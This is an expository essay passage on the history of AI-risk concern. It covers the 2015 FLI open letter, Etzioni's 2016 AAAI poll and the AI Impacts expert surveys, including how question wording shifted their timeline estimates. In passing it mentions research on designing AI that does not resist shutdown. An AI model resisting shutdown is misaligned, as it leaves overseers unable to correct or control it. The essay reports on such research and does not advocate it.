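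The three men did not reach their worries separately. Hawking was the first of them to be connected to the safety institutes. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking's on the team* lists him as an adviser to CSER while its founders were still setting it up, and his article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek appeared before *Superintelligence*, which came out that summer. CSER grew out of a taxi ride that the philosopher Huw Price shared with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in Copenhagen in 2011. Tallinn told Price that he spent much of his time persuading people to pay more attention to the risk from AI. They founded the centre with the astronomer Martin Rees, and Tallinn provided the first money.

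Price told Hebden that they had filled the advisory board with extremely well-respected people "to counter any perception of flakiness". People who were already worried therefore helped make Hawking prominent in the debate. He may already have held his opinions when he joined, since people also join boards whose aims they share.

The wording of Hawking's statements shows a closer connection. In *Transcendence trailer*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) guessed that Tegmark, one of FLI's leaders, had initiated and drafted the May 2014 article, because it closely resembled an earlier piece by Tegmark in content and style. The remark that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence appears in that article, in the open letter FLI drafted in January 2015, and in Hawking's 2018 chapter. The chapter also reuses the analogies of the alien message and the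 anthill, and the letter's long passage on the history of AI research. Because the article, the letter and the chapter share some sentences, they are not three separate judgments.

Musk joined CSER's advisory board "several months" before his MIT remarks, according to CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, which would have been roughly when he was recommending Bostrom's book. He later sat with Hawking on FLI's scientific advisory board. The announcement *Effective Altruism Global SF panel on AI* dates his EA conference panel with Bostrom, Russell and Soares to 1 August 2015. It covered the relationship between effective altruism, AI and "astronomical stakes", the idea that the whole long-term future might depend on what people do now. The panel took place nine months after the MIT remarks, so it can't explain how his worry began.

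Musk's timeline probably came from a different source than his worry. He said he knew how fast AI was progressing because of his exposure to DeepMind, and he could not have got a warning of five to ten years from Bostrom's book, which leaned towards late dates.

In 2013, before Bostrom's book came out, Gates showed little worry and gave a very late date. By the end of March 2015 he had said he agreed with Musk and had recommended the book at Boao. Musk's and Bostrom's arguments may well have persuaded him, which would make his worry less independent than it looks on a list of names, though he could still have thought it through carefully. He seems to have reached the 2093 estimate on his own.

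These circles overlapped. In *Advisory Board additions*, CSER welcomes Russell together with the philosopher Peter Singer, whom it calls a leading figure in effective altruism.

### The objection that they were not AI researchers

Hawking was a physicist, Musk built cars and rockets, and Gates had made his name in software. Reporters easily found people in the field who disagreed with them. Carpenter thought people would remain in charge of the technology for "a decently long time". A few days before Gates's Reddit answer, Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft's research division, said he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*. On Reddit, a teacher of AI told Hawking that the media had overblown the dangers. The teacher thought the real problem was that complex code behaves unpredictably in unusual cases. In the teacher's view,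 software has no motives and only optimises, ruthlessly, whatever function its designers wrote.

Hawking agreed with much of this. He replied that the media often misrepresented what people said, and his own example of the dam and the anthill is close to the teacher's ruthless optimiser. He and the teacher differed mainly about how capable such a system might become.

The best reply to the objection is that AI researchers had joined the warnings. Russell, who signed the May 2014 article, co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a leading textbook in the field. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) lists all three founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, and Tom Dietterich, the president of the main professional association for AI, among the first signers of the January letter. Horvitz signed too, only weeks before reporters contrasted his views with Gates's.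 His positions were consistent, because the signers asked for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and a person can want that without expecting a catastrophe.

This reply shows that the subject deserved serious attention, but it doesn't support an early date. Neither the article Russell signed nor the letter the researchers signed says when human-level AI will arrive. When the AI graduate asked Hawking about timing, he pointed out that the researchers disagreed, and he did not claim to know better than they did.

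## The 2015 open letter, and the dispute over what experts believed

The letter came out of a conference held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and CSER provided the money and organisational support, according to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). Nine of the eleven people on the scientific organising committee worked in AI, including Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz and all three founders of DeepMind. None of the eleven came from MIRI or FHI, although FHI's Nick Bostrom gave a talk and MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky sat on a panel.

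The organisers set aside a whole morning for discussion of how and when researchers might create human-level AI. That afternoon Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, discussed whether an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself faster and faster) was science or fiction. The organisers kept reporters out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission, so there is no public record of who gave which date.

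The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the one pooled result FLI published from the conference. The AI researchers there gave a median year of 2045 for human-level AI, though some guessed hundreds of years or more. That is only five years earlier than the median of the most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and the difference may not be meaningful, because FLI doesn't give the number of answers or its definition of human-level AI. The median was still about thirty years away, even though these researchers had come to a meeting about AI safety and several worked at companies trying to build AGI.

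### Musk's gift and the grants

CSER announced on 15 January, four days after it announced the letter, that Musk was giving $10 million for research on safe and beneficial AI. FLI would run the programme, and most of the money would go to technical work, according to CSER (2015). Explaining the gift, Musk said, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," and added that he agreed with them (Oxford Martin School, *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, 2015).

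FLI planned to spend about $6 million in the first round, and nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy followed the process closely, with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, and concluded that FLI would have to turn away good proposals. It added $1,186,000. In July 2015 FLI announced 37 winning projects. One, at MIRI, was about keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Others dealt with the economic effects of AI, human control of weapons, and AI systems that can explain their decisions.

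When Open Philanthropy explained its grant, it said it was plausible that AI would match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks "sometime this century", and gave no narrower date. So in 2015, EA's main funder was paying for this research without committing to a shorter timeline than the outside experts'.

### What the signers agreed to

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), begins with recent successes in speech recognition, image classification, driverless vehicles and machine translation. The signers write that once such systems become commercially valuable, even small improvements are worth large sums, which attracts more investment. They see "a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily" and expect its effects on society to grow. They ask for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial",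 writing that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

Someone who expected HLMI in 2150 could agree with every sentence of the letter. It gives no year, range or probability for advanced AI, and it does not use the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "human-level". The closest it comes to a warning is a phrase about avoiding "potential pitfalls". The signers call the research "important and timely" because AI is already moving from the laboratory into practical use.

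The signers attached a longer document with examples of the research they wanted. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) is its published version. Daniel Dewey was then at FHI, so one of the three was plainly EA-aligned. The first half of the document covers problems that were already close in 2015, such as unemployment, legal liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons and privacy.

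The second half is about AI that could surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write that researchers' estimates of the chance of success "in the foreseeable future" vary widely, but that few would say with great confidence that it is negligible. They recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example is a good reason to distrust confident sceptics, but AI researchers have often been too optimistic. FLI's page on myths quotes the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth project, whose organisers hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in two months towards machines that use language and improve themselves.

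Their main argument does not depend on when advanced AI will arrive. People insure their homes without expecting a fire, and a modest investment in safety research likewise makes sense if the probability of success in building such AI is merely "nonnegligible". The comparison is weak in one respect, because a home insurer pays if the house burns down, while safety research done decades in advance may turn out to be useless. Open Philanthropy named this as the most significant risk of its grant.

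The document discusses superintelligence cautiously. It draws on Bostrom and MIRI for some of its research problems, such as how to design a system that does not resist being switched off. But it also quotes an expert panel that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened in 2008 and 2009. The panel reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", though its members thought that more research on unexpected behaviour in complex systems would be valuable.

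Reporters often missed this caution. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accuses CNET and the BBC of turning the letter into a call to protect humanity from machines. Selman, who contributed to the letter and the research document, told the magazine that one purpose had been to calm the hysteria. He said one could worry about superintelligence, "but it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought AI would match people at some skills, such as speech and vision, within 10 or 20 years, but was much less sure that computers would ever be great programmers or mathematicians.

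Selman did not speak for everyone involved. After Musk announced his gift, the magazine added a note that it had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. The letter was broad enough for both Selman and Musk to support. Musk's appeal to "all these leading AI researchers" is therefore weaker support for his main fear than it seems, because they had agreed that safety research was worth doing, and at least one of them did not share that fear.

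### Who signed, and whether Gates did

CSER counted over 70 signers on 11 January 2015. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark reported nearly 7,000 when AI Magazine printed their article that winter, and the counter on FLI's website later reached 11,251. The total includes many people who aren't AI researchers, so FLI's list of 86 prominent signers is the best guide to expert support. The table sorts some of them by their main role in 2015, although several would fit in two rows.

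| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| AI researchers | Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Peter Norvig, Tom Dietterich, Oren Etzioni, Toby Walsh |
| Founders and heads of companies | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind); Elon Musk; Steve Wozniak (Apple); Jen-Hsun Huang (Nvidia) |
| Other scientists and scholars | Stephen Hawking, the geneticist George Church, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson |
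| EA or AI safety groups | Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg (FHI); Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Luke Muehlhauser (MIRI); Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price (CSER) |

Most of the 86 were AI researchers, and only 13 worked at MIRI or FHI or had founded CSER. That slightly undercounts EA-aligned people, because the list gives some of them other labels. Paul Christiano, for example, who later led one of the 37 projects, is listed as a Berkeley graduate student. Even so, critics could not dismiss the letter as the work of a few effective altruists, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, three of the most respected researchers in the field, had signed it.

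Gates is not on the list. He almost certainly hadn't signed when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) drew it up, since FLI would be very unlikely to include Apple's co-founder and leave out Microsoft's. He could have signed later, as thousands of others did, but there is no good evidence that he did. The belief that he signed probably comes from pages that mention all the famous names together. FLI's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* includes him among people who had recently expressed concern "in the media and via open letters", without specifying who signed which letter. Fortune (2015) opened its story about the grants by asking what Hawking, Gates and Musk had in common, though Gates had no part in the programme.

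### Signers who thought advanced AI was far away

Within weeks of the letter, Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney and one of the first to sign, wrote in The Conversation that AI able to threaten society's future was probably still some way off. He joked that AI researchers had been predicting for 30 or 40 years that it would take another 30 or 40, and said he and most of his colleagues would still give that answer. That puts his estimate between 2045 and 2055, very close to the median of the most-cited researchers.

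LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, signed the letter although he thought an AI takeover extremely unlikely. He wrote in February 2016 that any risk of one was at least a few decades away. He thought a takeover would also require many stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. A year later he told the Wall Street Journal that researchers were "still quite far from building artificial general intelligence", as Castellanos (2017) reported in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*.

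In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016), the former head of MIRI, quoted the February post and agreed with its timeline. He wrote that he and Bostrom had been saying the same thing all along, but that LeCun had phrased it "as though he's disagreeing with someone". LeCun and Muehlhauser did disagree about the danger, which worried LeCun much less. LeCun was arguing against the idea of a malevolent machine, while Muehlhauser, like Hawking, feared a competent machine with badly chosen goals.

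Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had publicly attacked Musk's and Hawking's warnings a month before the letter. In an article that the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes at length, he argued that the people who feared AI were confusing intelligence with autonomy. He wrote that AI was "at a very early stage" and that the best programs could not pass a science test for ten-year-olds. He could sign the letter without contradicting any of this. He and Daniel Weld, another signer, had already written in 1994 that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark quote that line.

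In 2016 Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about on a time frame of more than 50 or 100 years. Legg, another signer, had published a forecast that implied a median date of about 2027 for AGI. The signers' timelines therefore differed by at least decades, and a signature alone is almost no evidence of when a person expected advanced AI.

CSER did not describe the letter as a response to an approaching deadline. Its executive director wrote about the letter in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015), an essay that CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre, also published. He thought human-level AI was "decades away, or possibly even centuries", and considered this lucky because people would need the time to prepare.

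### Etzioni's poll

By 2015 people on both sides were collecting the names of experts who agreed with them. Scott Alexander answered the writer Ramez Naam's list of unworried AI researchers with his own list, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He included only researchers who had made strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". The "and/or" meant that researchers who were worried but expected a long wait could qualify. His list was therefore evidence that respected researchers took the subject seriously, but not of how soon they expected superintelligence.

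Etzioni tried to replace the lists with a poll. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it usually honours for major contributions to AI over at least ten years. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) gives the results, shown here with the number of people each percentage represents.

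| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Hinton, Norvig and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were among those who replied, according to Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*.

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He complained that Bostrom's main evidence about when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys, and offered his own survey as a correction. He counted answers of "never" or more than 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded that about 92% of the Fellows put superintelligence there. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reproduces some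 of the Fellows' comments. One expected it to take "way, way, way more than 25 years", and most likely centuries. Another called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and was tempted to call him "the 'Donald Trump' of AI".

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

Russell had taken part in the poll and had answered "more than 25 years". Etzioni's reading therefore counted him as evidence that experts saw no threat, although he was one of the best-known researchers warning of one. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Allan Dafoe and Russell, replied in the same magazine. Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale and a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The institute mentioned his position there when it announced the article, but the magazine gave only his Yale post.

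Their main objection was that Etzioni had asked the 80 Fellows when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would threaten humanity, and had then drawn a conclusion about danger. Müller and Bostrom had asked the most-cited researchers something close to the second question in a small survey, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically.

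Dafoe and Russell also rejected the idea that people should ignore a risk because it is distant. By that logic, they wrote, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change too. Bostrom's case did not depend on an early date either. He had written in *Superintelligence* that it was "no part of the argument in this book" that a big breakthrough was close. Russell and Bostrom both accepted that superintelligence was probably more than 25 years away, but thought that work on controlling it should already have begun.

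The climate comparison is a good objection to Etzioni's headline, but not to everything he believed. Climate scientists in 2016 could measure warming that had already happened and knew which gases caused it, whereas nobody could measure superintelligence or be sure what kind of program would produce it. A sceptic could accept that distant dangers matter and still think it was too early to do anything useful about superintelligence.

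Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, was friendly. He apologised for quoting the comparison with Trump and said Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but maintained that people should judge claims about AI risk with data and that his article had supplied it. He wrote that they still differed on many details, but he did not answer the objection that his poll contained no question about risk.

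### What the 80 answers can support

The poll is strong evidence only that senior AI researchers did not expect superintelligence by 2026. If eight of the 193 Fellows (about 4%) had expected it, a random sample of 80 would have missed all eight only about 1% of the time. The 80 who replied weren't a random sample, and Fellows with early timelines may have kept quiet, but it is hard to believe that many did.

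Etzioni's survey is much weaker evidence about later dates, because 54 of the 80 Fellows chose the same answer, "more than 25 years". A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and one who expected it in 2400 would both have chosen it. Walsh thought the question was also ambiguous, since Etzioni did not say how likely superintelligence had to be by the date a Fellow chose. Walsh noted that if the Fellows meant a date by which they were 90% sure it would arrive, their answers looked similar to those in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

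They are also compatible if the Fellows were estimating the date by which superintelligence had an even chance of arriving. The most-cited researchers' medians, treated as a single forecast with the probability spread evenly between the stated years, give HLMI about a 35% chance of arriving by March 2041, when Etzioni's 25 years end. A Fellow with that forecast would still have answered "more than 25 years", and superintelligence is harder to reach than HLMI. The Fellows who Etzioni said put superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon" could therefore include some who gave HLMI a one in three chance of arriving within those 25 years.

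The 20 Fellows who answered "never" are Etzioni's strongest evidence. Only seven of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents had ticked "never" for a 50% chance of HLMI. The surveys used different definitions, and a person can believe that machines will do most jobs without believing that they will far surpass the best human minds at nearly everything. But a quarter of the Fellows who responded is still a large share of such an eminent group. Dafoe and Russell mentioned this result only indirectly, when they said Etzioni could just as well have written that 75% of experts thought superintelligence "inevitable". That overstates the result, because a Fellow who picked a date may have thought it only somewhat more likely than not that superintelligence would ever arrive.

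Etzioni and Russell disagreed about whether a danger decades away was urgent, but not much about dates. Etzioni was thinking in terms of 50 or 100 years, Russell had answered "more than 25", and both had called for research on safe AI by signing a letter. A survey that collects only dates cannot settle their disagreement.

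## AI researchers' forecasts from 2016 to 2023, and how wording changed them

In 2016, Etzioni asked the AAAI Fellows to choose from four answers. That year, AI Impacts began asking AI researchers for years and probabilities, in what became the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost identical questions. That makes it the best record of how outside experts' timelines changed.

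For the first two surveys, AI Impacts invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, and from then on it invited about 20,000 people each time.

| Survey | Replies | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
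| Summer 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | – | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for surveys up to 2023 come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which in one place also gives 2136 for the 2016 jobs forecast. The dates for the 2024 survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), because AI Impacts did not publish that survey until September 2026. Some writers give the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, the figure AI Impacts first released. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) attributes the difference from the later figure to small changes in code and data cleaning.

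The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by 13 years in about 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The wider list of venues doesn't explain the jump, since the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave almost exactly the same HLMI date as those who hadn't.

Forecasts for particular tasks changed far less. AI Impacts asked about 32 tasks in both 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry and writing simple Python code. On average, the expected date moved only one year earlier, and for 11 tasks it moved later. Most of these tasks were thought to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, researchers had clearly changed their minds more about AI in general than about these tasks. Perhaps ChatGPT persuaded them that one system could handle many kinds of work, or the excitement of that year affected their answers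 to the vaguer question.

### How many answers become one year

None of the years in the table is a typical respondent's answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and her colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution, a type of smooth curve defined by two numbers, as closely as possible to each person's three points. This gave them that person's probability for every year.

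A curve defined by two numbers can't always pass exactly through three points, and some of the fits are poor. Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 answers, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), published on AI Impacts' website, shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gives 99.98%. But the combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

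The next step matters more. If F<sub>i</sub>(t) is respondent i's probability that HLMI has arrived by year t, the combined forecast for n respondents is the plain average:

F(t) = (F<sub>1</sub>(t) + F<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + F<sub>n</sub>(t)) / n

The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Suppose there are only three respondents.

| | By 2035 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 80% | 100% |
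| Researcher B | 10% | 40% |
| Researcher C | 0% | 10% |
| Average | 30% | 50% |

A's median falls before 2035, but B and C both think HLMI will more likely than not arrive after 2060 or never. The headline would still be that AI researchers expect HLMI by 2060, because an average of probabilities gives a lot of weight to a confident minority.

Grace and colleagues also included people who answered "never". In the 2023 survey they entered such answers as 100 million years, so a person who answered "never" at every probability level adds almost nothing to the average probability for any year of interest. Müller and Bostrom's medians left out everyone who answered "never". This difference would make ESPAI's dates somewhat later than theirs even if the two groups of researchers held the same views.

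### Every task, or every job

AI Impacts defined HLMI in terms of tasks and full automation of labor in terms of occupations. Full automation of labor arrives when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Every job consists of tasks. A surgeon, for example, reads scans, plans operations, cuts and stitches. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in any job. So full automation of labor should come no later than HLMI, and it should be at least as probable by any given year.

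The 2023 respondents put full automation of labor 69 years later than HLMI. AI Impacts asked some of them for the probability within 20 years, and Adamczewski reports median answers of 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation of labor. The two questions went to different randomly chosen groups, so individual researchers didn't necessarily contradict themselves. But random groups of this size should hold much the same beliefs, so the gap must come from the questions.

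Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. In the preprint, they suggest several:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- The jobs question came at the end of a series. Respondents had already considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go.
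- People may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- They may have answered about when employers would actually replace workers, despite the instruction.

Asking about jobs seems to make forecasts later, and having to think of a job that is very hard to automate can't be the only reason. Respondents also expected the work of surgeons and AI researchers to be automated later than HLMI, and they answered those questions before they had to think of the last job to be automated.

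Misreading is plausibly part of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for forecasting AGI, describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question told people not to consider deployment. If reviewers with the survey paper in front of them read it that way, some researchers hurrying through a 16-minute questionnaire probably did too.

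AI Impacts also estimated the date in a third, rougher way. It asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a fifth of the distance in five years would need another twenty years at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years researchers gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for full automation of labor. This is some evidence that the HLMI answer better reflects what researchers believed, but it is weak because an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

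### Asking for a year, or for a probability

AI Impacts also split its respondents at random between two question formats. It asked half of them for the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. It asked the other half for the probability that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years.

People who named years expected HLMI much sooner than people who named probabilities. In 2023 the first group's combined forecast reached 50% in 2040, and the second group's in 2057. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in all three surveys they analysed, and not only for HLMI. Adamczewski gives the example of retail sales. When AI Impacts asked for the chance that machines could do the job by 2043, half of the answers were 50% or less. When it asked for the year the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% of the answers were 2043 or later.

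The two ways of asking may produce different answers because a cautious person asked about the next ten years can express doubt by giving a small percentage, while a person asked for a year has to name one, and the numbers that come readily to mind are 10, 20 or 50 years away. Nobody knows which way of asking gets closer to what people believe, or to the truth, so the published dates weight the two equally.

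Wording does not explain why the combined date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, since both mixed the wordings in the same way. Even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the combined date from 2022.

The wording effect does matter for comparisons with older surveys. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, the wording that gives earlier dates, and they asked about a machine that only had to match a typical worker in most professions. The median among the most-cited researchers in their survey was 2050, and the date in ESPAI three years later was 2061. Because the questions differed, the later date doesn't show that experts had become more sceptical.

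### How one survey can support both sides

If an EA-aligned forecaster had said in late 2023 that HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, her forecast could have looked either typical or unusual among AI researchers, depending on which number from that autumn's survey it was compared with.

| What the researchers were forecasting | Year with a 50% chance | Later than her date by |
|---|---|---|
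| HLMI, naming a year | 2040 | 0 years |
| HLMI, both wordings combined | 2047 | 7 years |
| HLMI, naming a probability | 2057 | 17 years |
| Full automation of labor, both wordings combined | 2116 | 76 years |

By quoting only one number from the same survey, a defender could accurately report that thousands of AI researchers agree with her almost exactly, and a critic could accurately report that they think her forecast is 76 years too early.

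The combined HLMI date is the fairest comparison for a forecast about HLMI, because it concerns the same event and doesn't depend on choosing the more convenient wording. Her forecast is seven years earlier, a real difference but small compared with the disagreement among the researchers. Many forecasts from people in EA are about AGI or transformative AI instead, so a seven-year gap between those and the HLMI date may not reflect a disagreement.

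The date for full automation of labor is still part of the evidence, but writers tend to leave it out. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for either milestone, six gave only the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and one gave both. A reader who knew the survey only through these citations would think experts' dates were earlier and more settled than they are.

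### Disagreement that a single median hides

Adamczewski reconciled the tasks and jobs questions by treating them as two ways of asking about one event and pooling the answers with equal weight. He also used the median respondent's probability for each year, whereas Grace and colleagues had used the average. The result is a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

If the people answering about jobs had a different event in mind, the pooled date of 2073 falls between forecasts of two events and isn't a forecast of either. Adamczewski was only moderately confident in pooling, and had very low confidence that the median was better than the average. He argues that readers will remember a single number whatever researchers publish, so researchers should provide one rather than let readers pick whichever suits them. He also points out that the original papers already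 pool answers from people who named years with answers from people who named probabilities, although those differ a good deal too.

Adamczewski's other change is easier to accept. Earlier graphs had a narrow band around the combined forecast, which showed how precisely the survey had estimated the average. Casual readers could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. Adamczewski replaced it with a band showing the middle half of respondents' forecasts. A quarter of respondents gave full automation less than a 1% chance of happening by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half ran from 25% to 100%.

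On full automation of labor alone, one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100, and another gave probabilities near 100%. Fewer people answered in between, so a combined forecast of 40% or 50% for those years represents almost nobody's view.

Part of this spread comes from the wording, since Adamczewski's range combines answers to different questions. But people who answered the same question still disagreed widely. These are the answers about HLMI from people who were asked to give a probability.

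| HLMI within | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (2033) | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| 20 years (2043) | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| 40 years (2063) | 10% | 50% | 95% |

At least 15% of them gave HLMI an even chance or better by 2033. Among the people who named years, at least 15% put the even chance within seven years, by 2030. With either wording, roughly one in seven published AI researchers had a timeline in 2023 that most people would have called very short. Effective altruists with such timelines held a minority view in the field, but hundreds of the surveyed researchers shared it if the whole sample was like the people who got this question.

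The researchers seem not to have realised how much they disagreed. When AI Impacts asked how far their view on HLMI's timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot".

### Other surveys and a set of interviews

Two more surveys came between the first and second ESPAI. In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences, and published the results in *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020). They asked what share of the tasks people are paid to do could be automated by AI. The median forecasts were a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% of them within 50 years.

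Those answers correspond to about 2043 and 2068, so automating a further nine percentage points of human work adds 25 years. ESPAI's definition of HLMI requires automating all human work. Much of the difference between early and late dates may therefore come from how complete the automation must be. Attendees at the conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the two general conferences, as AGI researchers had in the earlier polls.

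In late 2019, Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 ESPAI, led a survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 took part. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports their combined forecast of a 50% chance that, by 2060, machines will do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. This milestone is easier than ESPAI's, yet the 2022 ESPAI gave the same date. Either researchers in 2019 expected AI somewhat later than those in 2022 did, or respondents pay little attention to the exact definition.

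Interviews better show how firm these beliefs are. In early 2022, Vael Gates talked with 97 AI researchers, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS or ICML, about where AI was going and whether advanced systems would be safe. *Interviews with 97 AI Researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that about three quarters thought something like AGI would come eventually. Of these, about a third mentioned a date within 50 years, and more mentioned one between 50 and 200 years away. Over a quarter gave a very wide range or said they were unsure. A questionnaire that requires three numbers produces the same kind of curve for these unsure respondents as for those with firmer views.

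These dates are late even compared with those in the ESPAI survey of the same year. They came from conversations and had no fixed probabilities attached, so a person who said "a hundred years" might have meant an even chance by then or near certainty.

### Earlier dates without more worry

The ESPAI surveys do not show researchers becoming more afraid of AI as they came to expect it sooner. AI Impacts asked them to assume that HLMI would exist one day and to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, but the share of researchers who gave "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

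A related question concerned the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. In a break from the earlier pattern, the median answer rose from 5% to 10% in the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, while the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved another five years closer.

These answers are stronger evidence than the list of famous names that effective altruists are not alone in their worry. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Stuart Russell had described the problem that an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for and not what you want, and most respondents considered this problem very important or among the most important in the field.

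But they did not share the whole outlook. They generally didn't think Russell's problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, and 55% said people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

### Who answers, and whether they can forecast

Most of the people AI Impacts invited did not reply. If those who dismiss the subject were less likely to respond, the survey would make the field seem more worried than it is, and perhaps seem to expect HLMI sooner than it does. The link to EA strengthens this suspicion. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and AI Impacts is well known among people who work on AI safety.

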